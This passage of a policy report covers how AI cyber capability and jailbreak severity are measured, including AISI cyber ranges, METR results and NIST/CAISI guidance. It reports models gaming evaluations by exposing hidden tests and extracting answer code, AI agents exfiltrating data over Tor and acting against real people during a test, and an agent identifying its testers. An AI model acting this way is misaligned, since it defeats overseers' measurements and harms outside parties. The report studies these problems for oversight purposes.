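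### The precedent in software security

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as the kind of standard that AI lacks. CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and Log4Shell has the maximum score. The system began in a US government advisory council, but FIRST, a private association of security incident-response teams, now maintains it. NIST uses it in its National Vulnerability Database. The government therefore helped start the scale without having to run it permanently, and the companies whose software is scored do not control it alone.

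Attaching official duties to a severity score has a less encouraging history. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the US federal government for years set deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by their CVSS scores. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A basic CVSS score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based requirements with a decision framework, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

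The CJS scale accounts for some circumstances that CVSS ignores, notably the tools attackers already have. But it has no axis for what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on its own inside a company's production systems. The same technique could work on both, with very different consequences. CNAS proposes a different set of four axes, which partly fills this gap. Its "depth" axis separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. The other three are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

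### Problems with the scoring

Adding the scores treats a point on one axis as equal to a point on any other. If two jailbreaks match on the last two axes, one with 4 for capability gain and 0 for breadth has the same total as one with 2 for each. This is reasonable if every point multiplies the harm by the same factor, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying factors. With a factor of 3, both jailbreaks come to 3⁴, or 81 times the starting harm. But if a point of breadth only doubles the harm, the second comes to 3² × 2², or 36 times, while the first stays at 81 and the totals are still equal. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which describes an intention but doesn't establish that the points are equal. Graders could correct this case by raising the first jailbreak's level, since a severe output from a narrow technique is among Anthropic's reasons for raising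 one, but they could not correct an initial level that was too high.

Two careful graders may also disagree about the scores themselves, as happens with CVSS. On discoverability, for example, a grader could defend either the full score or zero for the technique in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the technique was so simple that it might as well have been public, which earns the full score. But Amazon reported it privately, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Before using the scale in a rule, a regulator should have several teams grade the same set of jailbreaks separately and see how often they agree on the level. Even a one-level disagreement would matter, because each level is supposed to be several times worse than the last.

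Some of this judgement can be replaced with counting. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a published formula:

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3D)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, S is the share of tested subjects on which it works, and D is the dangerousness of the output. Two people with the same test results should agree on V, M and S. However, the formula does not weight models by capability. A jailbreak that affects one of five vendors and one of 45 models scores at most about 6.5, even if it works on every subject and the output is as dangerous as possible. If that one model is the most capable in the world, a government may care more about this jailbreak than about one that works on all the weaker models.

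The most important objection to the CJS scale concerns who does the grading, which the draft leaves open. Capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the process, and a developer can influence that score most easily through its choice of comparison models, prompts and number of attempts. Resilient Cyber argues that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies under evaluation, just as they doubt software vendors that score their own flaws. Anthropic is working with other companies, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, so they too would lose business if a high score took it offline.

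Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of NIST, the NSA and Anthropic. CNAS would put the government in charge of assessing incidents. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. This handles the problem of capability gain better, because the testers would compare the models themselves. An industry body could still write the rules for scoring capability gain.

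The scale also covers only cyber risk. A jailbreak that unlocks both hacking and help with biological weapons gets no extra points for the biological help, however serious it is. CNAS's universality axis includes jailbreaks that work across several domains. Extending the CJS scale to biology would require a new baseline as well as new tasks. Its examples use scanners and public exploit tools as the baseline, so graders would need another way to establish what a would-be attacker could already do in a laboratory.

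### Use since July

Anthropic has begun to use the scale's terms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" and links to the draft. This claim is more useful than saying that the model has no jailbreaks, but it does not rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3, and its value depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

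A CJS level also applies only to the safeguards that were tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score taken with the classifiers on can go out of date, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. A CJS level would therefore need to be reported with the versions of the model and its safeguards and the date of the baseline.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It calls the scale an early draft, and the draft does not tie any level to government action.

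## British cyber tests and how test rules change a score

The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what the model can do without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, and its published results show how much test rules affect a score.

### The Last Ones

One of AISI's tests is a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers on four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026). The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in as a real attacker would. It must then carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

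A run counts as complete only if the model finishes all 32 steps. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to the Glasswing firms in April 2026, was the first to finish. It completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that a later version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed 3 of 10 runs on AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial control systems. The earlier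 checkpoint had got stuck in that network's ordinary IT systems.

In July, AISI added two models with public weights. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability.

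### What ten runs can establish

Suppose a regulator requires special treatment for any model that completes The Last Ones more than half the time. Neither 3 nor 6 successes in 10 attempts would show which side of that threshold a model falls on. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes and from about 31% to 83% for 6, so both ranges include 50%.

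With n runs, the interval excludes 50% only if the observed share differs from 50% by more than 0.98/√n. For ten runs, that is 31 percentage points, so a model must complete at most one run or at least nine. A model that completes 30% of its runs needs about 25 runs to be clearly below the threshold, and one that completes 60% needs about 97 to be clearly above it.

Those numbers assume that the observed share equals the model's true success rate, but by chance the observed share will often be closer to 50%. To have an 80% chance of a clear result, testers would need about 47 runs for a model whose true rate is 30%, about 194 for one at 60%, and nearly 800 for one at 55%. At $85 a run, 194 runs cost about $16,500, which a government can easily afford.

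Some models will still be so close to the threshold that no reasonable number of runs can show which side they are on, and the regulator has to decide whether to count them as above it. A rule that applies whenever the top of the interval is above 50% would cover both Mythos checkpoints and GPT-5.5, while a rule that applies only when the bottom of the interval is above 50% would cover none of them.

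Ten runs are also too few to compare models. The two Mythos checkpoints completed 3 and 6 of their ten runs each. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower gave AISI better evidence of improvement.

More runs on the same network reduce uncertainty only about how a model performs on that network. Testers need more networks to learn how it would do on others, and AISI had two. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* builds an index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds working exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on that index, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. But GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint had tied on The Last Ones.

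### One success or reliable success

The scoring rule matters as much here as in the invented forty-network test. A model with a 30% chance of completing The Last Ones on each independent try has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so the same 3 of 10 result can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which chance the rule uses. With that result, it is unclear whether the model succeeds more than half the time on a single try. It is fairly clear that the model has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, because that chance is above two-thirds even at the bottom of the Wilson interval. The regulator has to choose one of these two probabilities when it writes the threshold.

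The choice should depend on the attacker's budget. Ten full runs at Opus prices cost about $850, which is little for a criminal gang. But if the attacker has only 100 million tokens in total, each of ten attempts gets only 10 million, and no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

Splitting a fixed token budget into several attempts affects scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the average score rose from about 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose by less than three points, and three of the newest models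 did worse with ten short attempts. A standard that fixes only the total budget would therefore still let testers change the score by choosing how to divide it.

Scores also depend on whether models learn if their answers are right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added about 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Models in AISI's cyber tests do learn whether they have succeeded, which seems fair because a real attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked. A tester could not justify the same rule for a task such as planning a chemical synthesis, where the user may have no quick way to check the answer.

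### Elicitation gaps

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test gets out of a model and what someone who tried harder could get. AISI found a large gap by changing only the token limit on a suite of narrower cyber tasks, each of which asks the model to find and exploit a weakness. For each model, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

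Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks, because tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. They also understate progress, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress. The limit makes new results comparable with old ones, and without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Those are good reasons for a research institute plotting a trend, but a regulator who copied the limit into law would be assuming that attackers stop after 2.5 million tokens. A standard could require tests with a small fixed token budget for comparisons and a large one for the threshold.

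The right size for the second budget depends on the shape of the curve. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, suggests in a July note on metrics that a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the metric must account for spending. AISI is working on a similar idea, a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. But on The Last Ones, three of the five models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues were still improving at 100 million tokens. A low score on a rising curve is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so a developer should not be able to use it as proof that the model is safe.

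A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found refusals and faults in tool use. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but a few retries got past the refusals. A tester who counted each refusal as a failure would have underrated the ability of a model whose weights anyone can download.

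For its cyber tests, AISI gives models open internet access and switches off the developers' cyber classifiers, to match what a capable attacker could do. These conditions are also risky. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. A standard that requires realistic conditions must therefore also specify how testers contain the model.

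### How METR's score depended on cheating

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results from one set of runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

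| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

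GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below a 50-hour threshold under METR's usual method but exceed it under either of the other two. The choice of method would also change the model's rank. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Cheating is even harder to score in a cyber test, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some hacking ability without completing the assigned attack. The most sensible rule may be to count the task as failed and report the break-in separately, as evidence about both capability and propensity.

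The problem affects government testers too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat on some cyber tasks without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because AISI's AI monitor may have missed some attempts.

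Asking the models about their behavior did not reliably reveal cheating, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read test records by hand before it publishes capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. A standard that sets a short deadline for testing would have to leave time for this review.

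### Contamination, test awareness and saturation

The invented test kept its networks secret to prevent contamination, which occurs when training on test material inflates a model's score. The effect may be large. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a company blog post interpreting OpenAI's tables, reports that Astra's score on a cyber benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Contamination probably explains part of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. Either way, a legal threshold based on the old version would have given a very different impression of the model.

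Keeping tasks secret also means that models can't find the answers online, so testers can leave internet access on. But developers and outside researchers can't check secret tasks, so a faulty one may go unnoticed for a long time.

A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is kept secret. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

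Neither finding shows that a model deliberately lowered its score. But a capability test is accurate only if the model performs as well as it can, and a model that detects that it is being tested could hold back or behave better than usual. METR similarly notes that if future models show less bad behaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection. A standard can require testers to remove obvious signs of a test and inspect the model's reasoning, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

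A test is saturated when it becomes too easy to measure the best models. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of the tasks in AISI's narrow suite that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how quickly either model's success rate would fall on longer tasks.

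A saturated test can still support a threshold. If a rule applies to any model that can reliably do eight-hour tasks, a model with a perfect score on them is over the threshold, and the margin doesn't matter. Saturation becomes a problem when officials want to raise the threshold or treat the most dangerous of several models differently. They would then need new tasks, and scores on the old and new tasks would not be comparable unless testers ran some older models on both sets.

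### Writing the rules down

Government institutes learned from earlier joint exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", AISI wrote in 2025. A standard can settle most of these methodological choices before anyone sees a result, but it would have to give actual values, which NIST's draft guidance does not.

For The Last Ones, a standard might require the following:

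- Testers name the exact checkpoint they tested and switch its safeguards off.
- They make 200 independent runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and report how the success rate changes as the budget rises.
- A run succeeds only if the model completes all 32 steps within the permitted network. Staff read the records of successful runs, count cheating as failure, and publish how often it happened.
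- The report gives the success rate with its 95% interval, and the rule specifies which end of the interval counts against the threshold.

The first requirement matters because AISI got its 6 of 10 from a newer checkpoint of a model it had already tested. If a developer can submit one version and release another under the same name, the score may not apply to the version customers receive.

Testers also need to be free to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

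### Whether the score predicts harm

These rules would not make the test's results more applicable to real networks. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no working defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

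Running the test 200 times instead of ten would give AISI a much more precise success rate for this network, but no more information about defended networks. An attacker who makes ten easily detected attempts on a real company may lose access after the first, so the 97% chance of success in ten tries might not apply there at all. The test could also understate the risk, since a skilled human working with the model might get past steps where the model stalls alone.

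Testing models against better-defended targets helps, but the results are harder to summarise in one number. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI cyber-testing company Irregular, found that Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on what "well-protected" and "fully hardened" mean, and a regulator would have to define those terms before either could trigger a rule.

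AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and to track how AI-assisted penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) perform on real systems. A regulator could use these results to check whether models with higher scores break into more companies. The results would not measure how many people want to use a model for an attack, or how quickly defenders with the same model repair their systems.

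## The Commerce Department's AI testing centre

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, is the nearest American equivalent of AISI. People who want a US measurement standard most often propose that CAISI write it. The centre has tested unreleased models from several developers, and NIST has published a series of documents on how to test, but none of them sets a threshold. CAISI's budget is roughly an eighth of AISI's.

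### Changes of name and mandate

The centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was about to rename it, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. In June, the administration instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had said on May 27 that people wanted somewhere to find out whether someone had checked a model, and added, "we're not going to regulate it".

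The centre now has its third name, but the tasks NIST lists for it closely match those from June 2025. It is industry's main contact in the government for testing, and it helps companies develop voluntary standards. It also compares American AI systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. The centre can supply the measurement parts of a standard, but it has no authority to decide how much capability is too much or what happens when a model crosses that threshold.

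### Agreements and evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with the centre in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On May 5, 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow it to test models before and after release and to research their capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

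Developers may hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Testers can therefore use secret information about weapons and attackers. Experts from other departments contribute through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre convenes.

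Participation is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign an agreement. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements in May.

By then the centre claimed more than 40 evaluations, but only a few are public. Since the centre was renamed in June 2025, every model evaluation on NIST's list of its updates has been of a Chinese model, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Older entries include two pre-release tests that the centre ran with the British institute. Public information about the centre's test of Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic and an unnamed official.

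One reason for this secrecy is that a developer may refuse to share an unreleased model if the results could become public. Another is that some results would help attackers. But nobody outside the centre can check whether it tests two competitors in the same way, and a shared threshold would be fair only if it did.

The published evaluations mostly rank models against each other. In its July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) plots capability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of solving it, or about a 91% chance. The scale measures how much stronger one model is than another, but not whether either is dangerous.

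The centre often expresses such results as a time lag. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the lag for one Chinese model. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall capabilities on par with those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities on par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI, using The Last Ones, placed GLM-5.2 on par with the older Claude Opus 4.5. The two institutes used different tasks, so both could be right. But a rule for models "at Opus 4.6 level" would cover GLM-5.2 under the American result but might not under the British one.

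CAISI and the UK AISI can also work together quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, after which nobody could withdraw the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test that covered only cyber capabilities and whose result the institutes called preliminary.

### NIST's guidance on misuse risk

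The closest thing NIST has to a standard for security risk is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as NIST AI 800-1. It covers the deliberate misuse of general-purpose models, including for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It is still in its second draft, which NIST released in January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for such guidelines. NIST took comments until March, as announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, but its list of updates shows no final version.

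The draft sets out seven objectives, from identifying risks to disclosing how a developer manages them. The developer begins by writing threat profiles. Each names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks a model could help with, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what the attacker could do using existing tools.

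In the next step, testing, developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to more precise ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk. Testers may train the model further to draw out its full capabilities, and they should allow for any gap between their resources and a real attacker's.

The draft recommends testing safeguards with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team should be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If it has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or splitting the task into easier pieces.

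Testers often need a stand-in task because the real one would be illegal or too dangerous, and an appendix explains what they can infer from the results. If the stand-in is easier than the real task, failure is good evidence that the model can't do the real one, but success is only weak evidence that it can. For example, a model that can't find an obvious flaw in a few lines of code probably won't find a subtle one in a large program. Failure at a single necessary step can also be evidence that the model can't carry out the whole attack.

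A regulator could build a two-stage standard on this reasoning, with cheap tests that clear most models and expensive ones for the rest. But a model's failure at one step is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed and the attacker has no other way past that step. A trained chemist may need no help with a synthesis the model can't do, and still benefit from its help with everything else.

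The draft leaves the final decision to the developer, who should weigh the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Two companies could therefore get the same result, make opposite decisions about release and both follow the guidance. They could also choose different threat profiles, and so never run comparable tests.

The draft suggests a larger role for government in providing threat profiles. According to its appendix on chemical and biological risk, agencies have sensitive information about actual attackers and past incidents, and could give developers suitable profiles to test against. This may be the most useful thing a government could add, because companies can't easily get that information themselves.

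### Benchmarks and statistics

*NIST AI 800-2*, the draft guidance on benchmarks from January 2026, is narrower. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Evaluators choose the benchmark and decide what score is worrying. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31.

The draft concentrates on capabilities, and the International Network's guide also leaves out safeguard testing. The guide refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the special problems of testing agents. The unfinished AI 800-1 is the main NIST document that covers safeguard evaluations, the kind of test at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. The centre expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

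In a comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. In security testing, an average score can leave out a lot of information, and NIST's third document offers a way to recover it.

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is a finished report. Its main distinction is between benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the tasks in the test) and generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks).

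A model that solves the same 24 of the forty invented networks on every attempt has a benchmark accuracy of 60%, with practically no uncertainty. But if the forty are a random sample of all such networks, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 45% to 75%. A rule for models that solve at least half of these forty networks would clearly cover this one, but it is unclear whether a rule about at least half of all such networks would, because the interval extends below 50%.

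To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, NIST proposes a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, it treats the chance p that AI model i solves task j as a contest between ability a and difficulty d:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_i − d_j

The method treats the tasks' difficulties as draws from the wider population of tasks. NIST tried it on 22 models and three public benchmarks, and it gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It also flags tasks with odd difficulty estimates, which may be faulty. However, the method requires more assumptions about the data, and evaluators can check only some of them.

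The same method separates variation between questions from variation between repeated tries at the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but they more often got the same fallacy question right on one try and wrong on the next.

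This difference would matter a lot in a cyber test. At the extremes, one model always solves the same 83% of the networks and never solves the rest, while another has an 83% chance of solving each network on every try. With two independent tries per network, the first stays at 83% and the second reaches 97%. The second model is therefore much more useful to an attacker who can retry, although both have the same average score.

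AI 800-3 lets evaluators choose their method, on the grounds that no formula suits every evaluation. That is sensible for research, but a regulator who wants comparable scores would have to set the method for all evaluators.

### Incident practices and new tests

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while AI agents are being trained or tested. The practices cover containment, the problem AISI had in July. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations, to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway, and to keep the logs where agents can't change them. After an incident, developers should check that the new controls would have caught it, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

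According to the National Law Review, the document also defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the resulting action counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

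Shared definitions would let a government compare incidents across companies, which would be useful evidence about propensity. But companies judge for themselves what is "significant", and reporting near-misses is voluntary, so a low count may mean only that a company reports little. Company leaders also decide when the risk is low enough to start or resume a training run. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will be used in contracts and litigation.

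NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July, uses unseen test data and leaves less of the testing to developers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models only in selected areas. It is starting with large vision language models, which handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS. It is not starting with models' ability to help attackers. NIST's AI news page attributes the programme to the agency's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISSI.

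DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October, concerns security and uses questions that models have not seen before. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale has tested about 30 models. Sensible safeguards would make models refuse most often when a question carries high risk and little benefit, but Scale's researchers found no such relationship. The models also often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was.

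DualChem supplies tasks and scores but sets no limit that developers must stay within, because Scale leaves the interpretation of the results and the policy decisions to the government. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and released this first benchmark 20 months later. Scale's head of policy says the company could now repeat the work in other fields.

### Money, leadership and the White House

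Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, which easily covers the computing costs of a test such as The Last Ones. Paying staff is probably harder, because they have to build new tasks before the old ones saturate, attack safeguards and read test records, all for several developers at once.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April, it got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.

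The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. Some work has still been published, however. NIST's list of updates includes the October practices and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. Even before the summer, the centre had published little on American models.

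In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and possibly more money.

The second group has a point, because the centre has no power to make a developer hand over a model or act on a result. Lutnick's department had that power in June through export controls, and it remains unclear how much testing preceded his order. A centre with the White House's attention might get results to officials before they act, and developers would find it harder to refuse a request for access.

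If White House officials can influence the centre's measurements, and not only policy, they could change which tasks it runs or which results it releases to protect a company they favour or punish one they are fighting with. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since the centre publishes neither its tests of American models nor their results. Fixing and publishing the test rules in advance would reduce this danger, whoever the centre reports to.

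Decisions seem to be moving further from public view. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Trump created the force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the force reports directly to the President and his chief of staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. The NSA already leads work on the classified cyber benchmark.

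The centre also depends on the companies it tests, which could sign less generous agreements if they disliked its reports. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This may be because developers value competent government testing or because they prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic are also promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access to their models they can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role this leaves for government testing.

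### The bill to put the centre into law

A bill in Congress would establish the centre in statute, making it harder for a future commerce secretary to remake or close it. On June 25, 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

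Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding before the bill went further.

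An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill also has to pass the full House and the Senate. In November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, the Associated Press still reported the centre's annual allocation as $10 million.

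## The classified benchmark under the June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export order against Fable 5. It makes the NSA responsible for deciding how much cyber capability a model must have before the government asks for early access to it, a responsibility CAISI never had. The test and the threshold are classified, and the White House has not published the rules for developers.

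### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

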